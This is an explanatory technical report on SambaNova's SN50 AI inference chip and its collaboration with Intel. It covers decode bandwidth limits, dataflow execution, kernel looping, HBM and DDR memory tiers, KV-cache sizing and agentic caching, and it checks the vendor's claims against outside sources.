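# SambaNova's SN50 inference chip and its partnership with Intel

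## What was announced, and what AI inference demands of a chip

The SN50 is a chip for AI inference, the work of running a trained AI model to answer requests. SambaNova, a chip company in San Jose, California, introduced it on 24 February 2026. The same day, it announced a Series E funding round of more than $350 million, which included Intel's venture arm, Intel Capital, and a planned multi-year collaboration with Intel. Under the plan, SambaNova would expand its cloud service on servers with Intel's Xeon processors, the two companies would combine their hardware into joint systems, and Intel would help sell them through its own channels (SambaNova, 2026). SambaNova promised to ship the SN50 later that year and claimed a top speed five times that of competing chips. Intel had earlier tried to buy SambaNova, but the talks had stalled by January, according to CRN's *Intel Inks ‘Multiyear’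 AI Inference Deal With SambaNova After Acquisition Talks End*.

SambaNova started in 2017. Its founders, according to SambaNova's *About us*, were two Stanford professors, Kunle Olukotun and Christopher Ré, and a semiconductor executive, Rodrigo Liang, who is now the chief executive. Olukotun had been designing chips with several processors on them, and Ré had been building the machine-learning systems that ran on such chips. The company designs chips, builds the racks that house them, writes the compiler that translates AI models for them and runs a cloud service that uses them. It calls its type of chip the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit, or RDU. The SN50 is the fifth generation. Peddie (2026), in *SambaNova scales dataflow for AI inference*, describes its market as AI agents (programs that call a model again and again to carry out a task), models that handle very long texts, and business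 services.

Intel's Xeon processors run ordinary servers, but most AI work happens on graphics processing units, or GPUs, a market that Nvidia dominates. Intel has tried to enter the AI chip market through acquisitions before. In 2016 it paid $400 million for Nervana Systems, and three years later it paid $2 billion for Habana Labs, but neither purchase did it much good, according to The Next Platform's *SambaNova Pits Its Engineering Against Nvidia For Agentic AI*. SiliconANGLE's launch-day report, *SambaNova steps up its challenge to Nvidia with new chip* (2026), also said Intel had largely missed out on the market. Intel is still developing its own chips. It told CRN that the SambaNova deal complements a strategy running from Xeon processors to GPUs, and in 2025 it committed to a new data-center GPU every year.

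Intel Capital had already invested in SambaNova, leading its $150 million Series B round in April 2019, according to SambaNova's *$150M Raised for Series B Funding* (2019). Even so, SambaNova's website now lists Intel Capital among the "new investors" of 2026, while the copy of the announcement on Intel Capital's site, *SambaNova Unveils Fastest Chip for Agentic AI, Collaborates with Intel* (2026), does not.

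### How a model writes an answer

A language model processes and generates text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. It handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. The model appends each new token to the text and runs again to get the next, so in the basic version of this procedure, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 runs.

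Prefill and decode put very different loads on a chip. A model consists mostly of weights (or parameters), billions of numbers set during training, which the chip has to fetch from memory and multiply with on every run. In prefill, the chip uses each weight it fetches for every token of the prompt, often thousands of them, so the speed of the arithmetic limits the speed of the whole phase. In decode for a single request, it uses each fetched weight for only one token, so it finishes the arithmetic almost immediately and then waits for the next weights to arrive.

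*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, illustrates the imbalance with Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip that can do about 240 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. With two-byte weights, a prompt of more than about 240 tokens keeps the arithmetic units busy. By the same calculation, decode for one request leaves more than 99 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

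Chip makers have mostly been widening this gap. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, a 2026 paper by Ma and Patterson of Google, reports that Nvidia's GPUs became 80 times faster at 64-bit arithmetic between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the chip, grew only 17-fold. It adds that GPUs and TPUs for inference have historically been scaled-down versions of training chips. This design suits prefill, which resembles training, much better than decode.

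To write each new token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights and also intermediate results, known as keys and values, for every earlier token in the text. The server stores these results in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them each time. How To Scale Your Model puts the cache for Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, at 160 kibibytes per token. Each of the model's 80 layers stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, and each key or value consists of 128 one-byte numbers. A text of 32,768 tokens therefore needs more than 5 GB, and every user's conversation needs its own cache. The weights take 70 GB at one byte each, but all users share them.

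The KV cache is also the only large piece of data that has to pass from prefill to decode. An operator can therefore run the two phases on different machines and send the cache from one to the other, which is called disaggregated inference. This lets operators use chips that are good at decode but only passable at prefill.

SambaNova analyzed six configurations of large models for its *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), and decode took between 75 and 97 percent of the running time. SambaNova, which sells a decode chip, chose the configurations, and the 97 percent figure comes from a case with a single active request, when decode is least efficient. But it is not in dispute that decode takes most of the time, and agents increase its share because they generate long chains of reasoning before they produce anything a user sees.

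### Fast memory is small, and large memory is slow

If decode speed depends on how fast data can be fetched, the type of memory matters a great deal. SRAM sits on the chip, among the arithmetic units, and is by far the fastest. It also takes up a lot of chip area, so a chip can't hold much of it. Groq's inference chip, for instance, has hundreds of megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of roughly 80 terabytes per second (TB/s), according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). A 70 GB model would have to be split across hundreds of these chips.

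High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed right beside the processor. DDR is the ordinary memory of servers, in modules on the circuit board. Ma and Patterson give ballpark figures for both: one stack of the newest HBM holds 48 GB and delivers 1,638 GB/s, while one DDR5 module holds 64 GB and delivers 51 GB/s. So HBM is about 32 times as fast for somewhat less capacity. It has also been getting more expensive per gigabyte, by about 35 percent from 2023 to 2025, at a time when the price of older DDR4 memory was falling by nearly half. (In 2026 the prices of all kinds of memory jumped.)

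Moving data farther takes more energy as well as more time. Patel and Singh estimate that fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip.

Most AI chips use SRAM and HBM, while the DDR sits in the host server. The Next Platform points out that the SN50 has all three, with its DDR on the accelerator card.

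### The bandwidth limit

These facts give a simple upper limit on how fast a model can answer a single request. Each token requires the chip to read the weights once, so:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Nvidia's B200 GPU has a memory bandwidth of 8 TB/s. To generate each token with a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, it must read 70 GB of weights, which takes 8.75 milliseconds. It can therefore produce at most about 114 tokens per second. More arithmetic power would not raise this limit, but storing the weights in fewer bytes would. Patel and Singh get 57 tokens per second for the same device at two bytes per weight, and 229 at half a byte. The device must also read the KV cache, which lowers the one-byte limit to about 106 tokens per second when there are 32,768 tokens of earlier text.

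One way around the limit is tensor parallelism, which splits each large calculation across several chips. Each chip reads only its share of the weights, so the chips' combined bandwidth is available for reading the model. But the chips must exchange partial results many times per token, and they may end up waiting for each other instead of for memory.

Another way is to change the model. In a mixture of experts, many of the weights are divided among sub-networks called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Z.ai, takes up about 370 GB at half a byte per parameter, but it reads only about 21 GB per token, according to Shan, Nishball and Quilici (2026), in *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. All the experts must still fit in memory, since any of them may be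 needed next, so a mixture of experts makes memory capacity more important relative to bandwidth.

On a server with eight B200s and 64 TB/s of total memory bandwidth, the limit for GLM-5 is about 3,000 tokens per second. Shan and colleagues stress that real GPU servers fall far short of this. The usual software runs a model as a long series of kernels, programs that each do one operation or a few fused together. Starting and synchronizing the kernels takes time, during which little data moves.

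Model Bandwidth Utilization, or MBU, measures the shortfall. Agarwal, Qureshi and colleagues, in *LLM Inference Performance Engineering*, define it as the bandwidth a system achieves divided by its peak bandwidth, where the achieved bandwidth is the size of the weights plus the KV cache, divided by the time per output token. Their example is a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each that takes 14 milliseconds per token. It moves 14 GB in 14 milliseconds, or 1 TB/s. If the hardware could move 2 TB/s, the MBU is 50 percent. The limit then turns into an estimate:

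tokens per second = memory bandwidth × MBU ÷ bytes read per token

At an MBU of 50 percent, the 114 tokens per second from before become 57. (A summary line in SambaNova's post equates bandwidth times MBU with tokens per second outright. That product is in bytes per second, and one still has to divide by the bytes per token.)

The correction can be large. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that Nvidia's H100 GPU reached only 19 to 31 percent of its bandwidth limit when it served single requests to models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The L4, a cheaper card with far slower memory, reached 35 to 81 percent with the same models. This makes sense because fixed delays take up a larger part of each step when the data arrives sooner. A chip with modest bandwidth and a high MBU can therefore, in principle, beat one with better numbers on its data sheet, and SambaNova's case for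 the SN50 depends heavily on this possibility.

### Speed for one user, output for all

Two common techniques can produce more tokens from each reading of the weights. Batching processes a group of requests, called a batch, in the same step. One reading then yields a token for each request, so total output can go far above the limit for a single request. Speculative decoding uses little computation to guess several tokens, then has the main model check them all in one pass. If the guesses are good, even a single request can gain more than one token per reading.

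Batching has a cost for the individual user, because every request brings its own KV cache. How To Scale Your Model gives the minimum time for a step as the size of the weights plus the batch size times the size of one cache, all divided by the bandwidth. Here is what the formula gives for Llama 3 70B on the 8 TB/s device, with one byte per number and 8,192 tokens of text per request:

| Requests in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
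|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 GB | 112 | 112 |
| 8 | 81 GB | 99 | 790 |
| 32 | 113 GB | 71 | 2,270 |
| 64 | 156 GB | 51 | 3,280 |

These values assume an ideal MBU of 100 percent. The first few extra requests add almost no time. By 64 requests the caches are larger than the weights, and the last doubling of the batch raises total output by only 45 percent. The caches also have to fit in memory. With a mixture of experts the early gains are smaller, since different requests use different experts and the chip has to read more of the weights.

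The column for each user is called interactivity, and the total is called throughput. Operators care about both because interactivity determines whether an answer feels fast, and throughput largely determines what a token costs, since the machine costs about the same per hour however many tokens it produces. Shan and colleagues compare a large batch to a bus, which is cheap per passenger but stops often, and a small batch to a race car.

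In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. The tenfold gain in speed thus made each token roughly 30 times as expensive to produce. Some customers do pay extra for "fast modes", and SambaNova claims its largest advantage at these high speeds, where GPUs do worst.

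## How the SN50 runs a model

### Kernel by kernel on a GPU

Most of a language model is a stack of decoder layers, which all have the same structure but different weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, has 32 of them. Each layer rescales the numbers that represent a token and multiplies them by several weight matrices. It then compares the result with the keys and values of earlier tokens, a step called attention, and sends the outcome through another set of matrices, the feed-forward network.

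A GPU runs this as a sequence of programs called kernels. For each kernel, it starts the program, reads the inputs from memory, does the arithmetic, writes the results back, and waits until all its cores have finished. Then the next kernel starts and reads those results from memory. Koeplinger, Sheeley and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Looping*, counted the kernels on an Nvidia server with eight H100 GPUs while it ran Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer took 10 kernels, and each token took 323, with 320 for the layers and 3 for the steps before and after them.

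The server produced a little over 300 tokens per second for one request and used 21 percent of its memory bandwidth. The model's weights take up about 16 GB, which the eight GPUs, at 24 TB/s in total, could read in 0.7 milliseconds, or about 2 microseconds for each of the 323 kernels. At 300 tokens per second, the average kernel took 10 microseconds. The remaining 8 microseconds or so went into starting kernels, exchanging partial results between GPUs and waiting for the slowest part to finish. Adding GPUs mainly shortens the 2 microseconds spent reading weights, so it helps little. *Dataflow Is All You Need* (Gandhi, Nandkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that going from two H100s to eight made the model only 1.42 times as fast.

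SambaNova employees wrote both papers and had a strong incentive to look for inefficiency in GPUs. But the 21 percent figure is in line with the 19 to 31 percent that *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* found for a single H100, and Koeplinger and colleagues used Nvidia's own inference software.

SambaNova tends to blame the trips to memory themselves. In SambaNova's *Introducing the SN50 RDU* (2026), the launch post for the chip, GPUs are slow because they make "redundant calls to off-chip memory". For decode this is a bit misleading. When Llama 3.1 8B processes a single token, one layer hands the next 4,096 numbers, or 8 KB, while the layer's weights take up more than 400 MB. Writing 8 KB to memory and reading it back adds practically nothing to the traffic. It costs time because the weights stop flowing while it happens. (In prefill, with thousands of tokens at once, the intermediate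 results run to tens of megabytes per step, and the traffic itself starts to matter.)

Shan and colleagues reached the same conclusion with newer hardware. Eight B200 GPUs have enough memory bandwidth to run GLM-5 at 3,047 tokens per second for one user. In SemiAnalysis's data, the best result with ordinary software was 256 tokens per second with short prompts. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, the best was 181, on a system that had 72 newer GPUs and used speculative decoding. The 3,047 limit doesn't include any speedup from speculative decoding.

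Programmers can reduce the overhead of launching kernels by recording the sequence once and replaying it, a feature Nvidia calls CUDA graphs. But the kernels remain separate, and the GPU still loses the data it held on the chip between one kernel and the next. Gandhi and colleagues add that recorded sequences work less well for mixture-of-experts models, where the path through the model changes from token to token. Newer GPU software gets much closer to the limit by imitating the dataflow chips described next.

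### One layer on the SN50

The SN50 is largely a grid of compute and memory units joined by switches that software can set. Before the model runs, a compiler assigns each operation to particular units and sets the switches so that the results of one operation go straight to the next. With this method, called dataflow execution, the chip does not run the model as a sequence of small programs.

xpu.pub's *New Funding and Chip Whisk SambaNova to its Next Stage* (2026) compares the design to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a customer can rewire after manufacture. An FPGA's building blocks are tiny, equivalent to about 30 logic gates each. SambaNova's are far larger, so there are fewer connections to configure and the arithmetic runs faster.

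Gandhi and colleagues describe the units in detail for the previous generation, the SN40 (also sold as the SN40L), which has 1,040 compute units and 1,040 memory units:

- A Pattern Compute Unit, or PCU, does the arithmetic. For matrix multiplication it works as a systolic array, a small grid of multipliers through which numbers move from left to right and from top to bottom while the results drain out at the end. For simpler operations it processes a stream of numbers as they pass.
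- A Pattern Memory Unit, or PMU, holds 512 KB of data and has its own circuits for calculating addresses and rearranging data, for instance to transpose a matrix.
- Address Generation and Coalescing Units, or AGCUs, connect the grid to the outside: to the memory beside the chip, the host server and other SambaNova chips.

The SN50 keeps all three, according to ServeTheHome's *SambaNova’s SN50 RDU for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers SambaNova's August talk at a chip-design conference. Software manages all of the on-chip memory, with the compiler determining what each PMU holds and when. In a GPU's caches, the hardware instead predicts which data the program will need again.

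A diagram in SambaNova's SN50 datasheet (2026) shows how the compiler might lay out a decoder layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, a token enters the layer as 4,096 numbers, which a few units first rescale. The rescaled numbers stream to units that multiply them by three matrices to produce the token's query, key and value. The PMUs next to these units hold pieces of the matrices, which the AGCUs have fetched from memory. In the attention region, other units compare the query with the stored keys of all earlier tokens and use the results to compute a weighted average of those tokens' values. The next region multiplies this average by another matrix, and the chip adds the layer's original input to the result. After a second rescaling, the numbers go through the three large matrices of the feed-forward network. Of the token's intermediate results in the layer, the chip writes only the new key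 and value to external memory, for the KV cache.

Each unit runs as soon as its input arrives, rather than on a central schedule, and passes on its output without waiting for the whole operation to finish. Neighboring units coordinate through short handshake signals, which according to Gandhi and colleagues take nanoseconds and usually overlap with the arithmetic. Some operations, such as transposition, need their complete input before they can begin, so the compiler sets aside buffers for them in the PMUs.

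While all this goes on, the next weights are already on their way. Each PMU that handles weights has two buffers. The compute units work from one while the AGCUs fill the other with the next tile, or block, of the matrix, and then the two swap roles. The chip can fetch this far ahead because the order of the weights is the same for every token, whatever the results turn out to be. (A mixture of experts is harder in this respect. With only a few requests in the batch, the chip can't tell which experts it needs until the model has chosen them.)

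Since the weights only pass through, the amount of on-chip memory a model needs doesn't depend on the model's size, as ServeTheHome notes. This matters because the SN50's on-chip memory could barely hold one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Dataflow can't remove the limit from the previous section, because the chip still has to read every weight from memory for each token, or once per batch. It only reduces the time the chip spends not reading weights.

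### From one layer to a stream of tokens

SambaNova needed several generations to get here. On the SN30, the chip before the SN40, the compiler cut a model into sections and loaded them onto the chip one after another, according to *DABench-LLM* (2026), a benchmark study of dataflow chips. Depending on the compiler setting, a section could be as small as a single operation, similar to a GPU kernel.

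On the SN40, SambaNova's compiler fitted an entire decoder layer into one kernel, so Llama 3.1 8B needed only 35 kernel calls per token, compared with 323 on the H100. But Koeplinger and colleagues found that the chips initially still spent more than 30 percent of the time for each token on synchronization between layers. The SN40 switched kernels less often than a GPU, but each switch could take longer, because a dataflow chip may have to load a new configuration onto all its units rather than fetch a few instructions.

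The remedy, kernel looping, relies on all the layers having the same structure. If the same kernel runs 32 times in a row and each output is the next input, the compiler can rewrite the 32 calls as one call with a loop inside. The configuration stays in place, each layer's output stays in an on-chip buffer for the next pass, and only the weights change. Generating a token then takes four kernel calls: one to look up the token's numbers, one for all 32 layers, one to score the possible next tokens and one to pick among them. This cut the time lost to synchronization by a factor of almost eight.

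With looping, eight SN40s reached 78 percent of their bandwidth limit on Llama 3.1 8B and more than 90 percent on the 70B version. They ran the 8B model about twice as fast as eight H100s, with roughly half the memory bandwidth. On 16 chips, looping made decode 1.6 times as fast on average across a range of models.

Gandhi and colleagues describe two further changes. First, each request in a batch now moves to the next layer as soon as it is ready. Previously, even inside the loop, all the requests had to finish one layer before any of them could start the next, so part of the grid stood idle at every layer boundary. Second, the SN40 can now generate several tokens in a row and report back to the host processor only at the end. The host used to take back control after every token to start the next one.

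These savings matter most for small models, whose layers run so quickly that any pause is long by comparison. They are therefore valuable in speculative decoding, where a small "draft" model often does the guessing. When an 8B model drafted nine tokens at a time for a 70B model, the H100 server spent 72 percent of each step on the draft model, which was supposed to be the quick part. Gandhi and colleagues report that 16 SN40s ran such tasks at 1.7 times the speed of the H100 server, with about the same total memory bandwidth. They measured the SN40s directly but calculated the GPU figure from separate runs of the two models. They say this overstates the GPUs' speed because it leaves out the overhead of coordinating the models.

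The SN50 works the same way. SambaNova says that its decoder program persists "across token steps" instead of stopping and resuming at kernel boundaries. But the high percentages above come from the SN40, running models that fit on 8 or 16 chips. For the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on 64 or more SN50s, SambaNova projects that 44 to 51 percent of the bandwidth will do useful work. This projection is hardly comparable with the H100's 21 percent, which is for a small model.

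### Two dies and "five times more compute"

The SN50 package contains two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, with stacks of HBM beside them. Each die is about as large as a chip-making machine can print in one exposure, according to ServeTheHome. The SN50 has no separate dies for input and output, unlike some other large chips.

In its launch post, SambaNova promises "five times more compute per accelerator" than the previous generation but doesn't specify the number format. The table on its product page, *Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit (RDU) Chip*, lists the SN50 at 1,600 TFLOPS (trillions of arithmetic operations per second) with BF16, a format that uses two bytes per number, and 3,200 with FP8, which uses one. It lists the SN40 at 640, which Gandhi and colleagues confirm is its BF16 speed. The factor of five therefore compares FP8 on the new chip with BF16 on the old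 one, and with BF16 on both, the SN50 has 2.5 times the compute.

| Chip | Manufacturing process | TFLOPS at BF16 | TFLOPS at FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SN30 | 7 nm | 688 | – |
| SN40 | 5 nm | 640 | – |
| SN50 | 5 nm | 1,600 | 3,200 |

For a customer with an FP8 model, peak compute may really have gone up fivefold. The SN40 could run models whose weights were stored in FP8, and Gandhi and colleagues used it for DeepSeek-R1 in that form, but FP8 arithmetic at double speed is new in the SN50, according to xpu.pub. The SN50 also accepts FP4 data, which saves memory by using half a byte per number, but processes it at FP8 speed.

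The SN40 had slightly less peak compute than the SN30 (the SN30 figure is from a 2024 SambaNova slide deck), so the SN50 is the first increase in two generations. Its peak BF16 compute exceeds that of the H100, which Koeplinger and colleagues list at about 1,000 TFLOPS.

The extra compute should help with prefill, large batches and speculative decoding. How much users will notice is unclear, because memory, not arithmetic, limits decode for a single request.

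SambaNova's product page and datasheet both list TSMC's 5 nm process for the SN50, the same as for the SN40. In February, The Next Platform tried to explain the factor of 2.5 with what it labeled as its own estimate. It guessed that SambaNova had doubled the number of units, raised the clock speed by 25 percent, and moved from 5 nm to TSMC's denser 3 nm process. The 3 nm figure is wrong.

This makes the rest of the guess doubtful too, since it relied on the denser process to make room for twice as many units. SambaNova may have freed some room by cutting on-chip memory from 520 to 432 MB, but that alone can hardly account for 2.5 times the arithmetic. The datasheet doesn't give the number of units or the clock speed. The commercial advantage of staying with the older process is clearer, since xpu.pub points out that a 5 nm chip costs less to develop than a 3 nm one.

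### What the compiler has to do

The drawback of this design is that a model needs a lot of preparation before it can run. On a GPU, a developer can try a new kind of layer by calling existing kernels. It may be slow, but it will usually work the same day, and engineers can speed up the slowest parts later. On the SN50, the compiler has to find a place on the grid for each operation, a route for each result and a buffer for any data that must wait. If the layer's structure changes, much of this plan changes too.

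Shan and colleagues report that the GPU software that imitates dataflow supported only a handful of models in August 2026. Each new architecture took "real engineering effort", because a different attention mechanism or way of choosing experts can invalidate much of the schedule. They add that dataflow chips have the same problem and that good compilers are notoriously hard to build. In their experience, AI coding agents speed up tuning within familiar patterns, but new kinds of transformation still need an expert.

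SambaNova says its compiler is general. Developers add a short annotation to the model's Python code to mark which operations belong together, such as those in one decoder layer. The compiler then finds the repeated calls and builds the loop automatically. Gandhi and colleagues applied it to models from five families: Llama, Qwen, Mixtral, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The models ranged from half a billion to 671 billion parameters and included mixtures of experts and several kinds of attention. This is decent evidence that the method isn't tied to one type of model, though it doesn't show how many engineers worked on each model or for how long.

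Older documents give some idea of the routine work. In slides for users at Argonne National Laboratory, SambaNova (2024) explained that a program needs recompiling only if the model's definition or input shape changes. If a model uses an operation that the compiler doesn't support, the developer has to rebuild it from supported ones. In the slides' example, a copy followed by an expansion replaces a PyTorch command that repeats a block of data. Rebuilding a small operation like this is easy enough, but a new attention mechanism would presumably take much more work.

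Compiling is fairly quick. The ALCF, Argonne's supercomputing center, tells users of its SambaNova system to expect it to take 20 minutes for a text-generation example with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. That figure is for an earlier chip and a model that SambaNova's software already supports. A more important figure for a buyer is how long after its release a model with a new architecture will run fast on the SN50. The launch post, product page and datasheet don't include this figure.

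## How the SN50 uses three kinds of memory

According to SambaNova's datasheet, the SN50 divides the weights and the KV cache among three kinds of memory, based on how soon and how often it uses them.

| Memory | Capacity per chip | Bandwidth per chip | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM, on the chip | 432 MB | over 60 TB/s on the SN40 | Tiles of weights and intermediate results in use |
| HBM2E, beside the chip | 64 GB | about 1.84 TB/s | Weights of active models, KV caches of current requests |
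| DDR5, on the accelerator card | up to 512 GB or 2 TB | about 0.1 TB/s on the SN40 | Idle models, stored prompts |

SambaNova's product page and datasheet list only capacities. The speeds for SRAM and DDR5 are those of the previous chip and are based on *SambaNova SN40L RDU*, a conference talk by SambaNova's architect, Prabhakar (2024). Prabhakar reported that the SRAM of 16 SN40s ran at petabytes per second in total and their HBM at 25.6 TB/s, or 1.6 TB/s per chip, and that switching to Llama 3.1 8B took under 0.01 seconds. That model's weights take up 16 GB, so the DDR of the 16 chips must have delivered at least 1.6 TB/s in total, or 100 GB/s per chip. Two of the DDR5 modules described by Ma and Patterson would provide about that much.

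Speed largely determines which data each memory holds. Suppose 16 SN50s are answering a request with 16 GB of KV cache, all of which they must read for each new token. Reading it from HBM takes about 0.5 milliseconds. Reading it from DDR at the SN40's speed would take 10 milliseconds, which alone would keep the answer below 100 tokens per second. DDR is therefore too slow for a conversation in progress, but it can hold the cache of one that is waiting for the user.

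SambaNova's product page lists a maximum of 512 GB of DDR5 per chip, but its datasheet lists 2 TB. For a rack of 16 SN50s, that is the difference between 8 and 32 TB. According to The Next Platform, customers can choose anything from 256 GB to 2 TB per chip. The product page also lists 512 GB for the SN40, but other sources give higher figures for that chip. Prabhakar's slides show 24 TB for 16 chips, or 1.5 TB each, and SambaNova's specifications for a 16-chip SN40 system list 768 GB each. So the 512 GB may well be a configuration that SambaNova currently sells rather than the most the chip can use.

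### Why the HBM is old and the SRAM smaller

The 1.84 TB/s figure for the HBM comes from The Next Platform, whose table of specifications combines official figures with its own estimates. In an August conference talk reported by ServeTheHome, SambaNova put the useful bandwidth of 512 SN50s at more than 350 TB/s, with an MBU in the 40 percent range. That comes to about 0.68 TB/s per chip, so the peak would be 1.7 TB/s if the MBU were exactly 40 percent. A peak of 1.84 TB/s would mean an MBU of 37 percent. SambaNova's numbers are approximate, so The Next Platform's figure looks about right.

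Nvidia's B200 has 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, more than four times as much. It also has 180 GB of a newer type of memory, HBM3E, according to a datasheet from the server maker Supermicro (2025). The SN50's memory is slow even for its smaller capacity. Reading all of its HBM once takes 35 milliseconds, compared with 22.5 for a B200. If a model uses all its weights for every token and fills the HBM of the SN50s it runs on, it can't generate more than 29 tokens per second for one user, however many chips there are.

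To generate tokens faster, an operator has to spread a model over more chips than are needed to store it. Llama 3.3 70B, another Meta model, has 70 billion parameters and fits on two SN50s at one byte per parameter, but two chips could generate at most 53 tokens per second for one user. The limit for 16 chips is about 420 tokens per second, and how close they get to it depends on the links between them.

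It isn't clear whether SambaNova went back to an older type of memory for the SN50. The Next Platform and SiliconANGLE's *SambaNova debuts self-configuring AI chip with 1,040 cores and high-speed memory* (2023) say the SN40 used HBM3, but SambaNova's product page now lists HBM2E for both chips. Either way, the capacity stayed at 64 GB, and the bandwidth rose by only about 15 percent, from 1.6 to 1.84 TB/s.

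Over the same generation, the chip's peak BF16 compute rose by 150 percent. To keep its arithmetic units fully busy, an SN40 had to apply each weight it fetched to about 400 tokens, and an SN50 needs about 870. This is an odd direction for a chip that SambaNova describes as "purpose-built for fast decode", since decode rarely processes that many tokens at once. Per chip, the SN50 improved far more at prefill than at decode. Its decode gains have to come mostly from using more chips together, storing weights in fewer bytes, or checking more guessed tokens per pass.

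Rodrigo Liang, SambaNova's chief executive, gave The Next Platform two reasons for the choice. The first is that the chip overlaps computation with communication, so with more compute and network bandwidth it doesn't need the newest specifications elsewhere. In SambaNova's account of the August talk, results from other chips can arrive directly in SRAM, without using HBM bandwidth, while the chip is already loading the next weights.

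This is a good argument for a high MBU, but overlap can't raise the HBM's bandwidth above its peak. At the 51 percent that SambaNova projects for DeepSeek-R1 on 64 chips, each SN50 would move 0.94 TB/s of useful data. A B200 moves as much at an MBU of 12 percent. GPUs sometimes fall below that. The best result that SemiAnalysis reported for GLM-5 with ordinary software, 256 tokens per second, is only 8 percent of the limit for eight B200s. But that was the speed for a single user, and a GPU that serves larger batches or runs better software should easily stay above 12 percent. The SN50 therefore beats a single B200 only in a narrow range, though prices and power consumption could still change the result for whole systems.

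Liang's second reason is that using HBM2E avoids the "congested supply chains" of HBM3E, which the makers of the largest AI chips compete for. This made sense for a small company that can't outbid Nvidia, but it may not help for long. ServeTheHome calls the choice "quite dated" and expects problems because HBM2E production is already ramping down. Tsai and Li report in *Samsung reportedly exits HBM2E under Chinese price offensive* that Samsung is scaling back HBM2E to focus on HBM3E and HBM4. SambaNova would then have to stock up, find another supplier or redesign the package, and an HBM shortage could limit how many SN50s it can build.

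Neither of these reasons explains why the SRAM shrank from 260 to 216 MB on each of the two dies. The dies are already about as large as they can be, so SambaNova most likely cut SRAM to make room for more arithmetic units. Dataflow makes the cut tolerable because the SRAM only has to hold the data passing through. Still, the SN50 has 0.27 MB of SRAM per TFLOPS at BF16, compared with 0.81 MB on the SN40, so the compiler has less room for buffers relative to the amount of computation.

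### How large a KV cache gets

The size of a KV cache follows from a model's dimensions:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A KV head is one of the separate sets of keys and values that each layer keeps. Llama 3.3 70B has the same dimensions as the Llama 3 70B of the earlier example, so at one byte per number it needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 bytes, or about 0.16 MB per token. The total grows in proportion to the length of the text:

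| Tokens of text | KV cache at one byte per number | At two bytes per number |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 1.3 GB | 2.7 GB |
| 100,000 | 16.4 GB | 32.8 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 164 GB | 328 GB |
| 10,000,000 | 1,638 GB | 3,277 GB |

(The last two rows are hypothetical, since Llama 3.3 70B accepts only about 131,000 tokens.)

A rack of 16 SN50s has 1,024 GB of HBM. With the model loaded at one byte per parameter, the remaining HBM can hold 58 conversations of 100,000 tokens each. If the rack used its DDR5 only for conversations, it could store about 500 more with 512 GB per chip, or about 2,000 more with 2 TB per chip.

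### What "agentic caching" does

SambaNova uses the term "agentic caching" for keeping the KV caches of earlier prompts in this memory and for keeping idle models ready there.

AI agents make the first of these valuable because they send nearly the same text again and again. A coding agent, for instance, reads some files, asks for a test run, waits for the result and then calls the model again with everything so far plus the test output. Without stored caches, the model would have to process the whole text from the beginning on every call. With them, the procedure is roughly this:

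1. On the first call, prefill processes the whole prompt and puts its KV cache in HBM.
2. The model writes its answer, and the cache grows with every token.
3. While the agent runs its test, the system can move the cache to DDR5, which frees HBM for other requests.
4. When the next call comes in, the system finds that its text begins exactly like the stored one and copies the cache back to HBM.
5. Prefill processes only the new text at the end, and decode begins.

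For 100,000 tokens with Llama 3.3 70B, a 16-chip rack would need about 10 milliseconds to copy the cache back, assuming that the SN50's DDR is as fast as the SN40's. Recomputing the cache would take more than half a second even at peak FP8 speed, because it requires about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations. At this length, about half of them are for attention and the rest are multiplications with the weights.

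Shan and colleagues illustrate how often this helps with a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded sessions of two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. The median input is 140,000 tokens, and at the median a perfect cache would already contain 99.2 percent of the input, leaving only about 1,100 tokens for prefill. Real systems will do worse, because they run out of space and discard caches. The match must also start from the first token, so if the agent changes one word near the beginning, the keys and values of everything after it are out of date. A cache also works only with the model that made it.

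GPU systems use similar techniques. The GPU software vLLM also reuses caches for prompts with the same beginning, and GPU servers can move those caches to the host's memory. In The Next Platform's view, SambaNova's advantage is that its DDR sits on the accelerator card, so data reaches the chip faster than over a link from the host processor. For long sessions, SambaNova also stores prompts on solid-state drives in the host server, according to *SambaRack*, the product page for its racks.

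The second use, swapping models, is simpler. When a request needs a model whose weights are in DDR5, the system copies them to HBM and starts the model's program on the grid. Weights don't change during inference, so the system can overwrite an old model in HBM without copying it back, as long as DDR5 still holds a copy. A 16-chip rack can hold 14 models of 70 GB each in HBM, without any KV caches, and over 100 in DDR5, even at 512 GB per chip.

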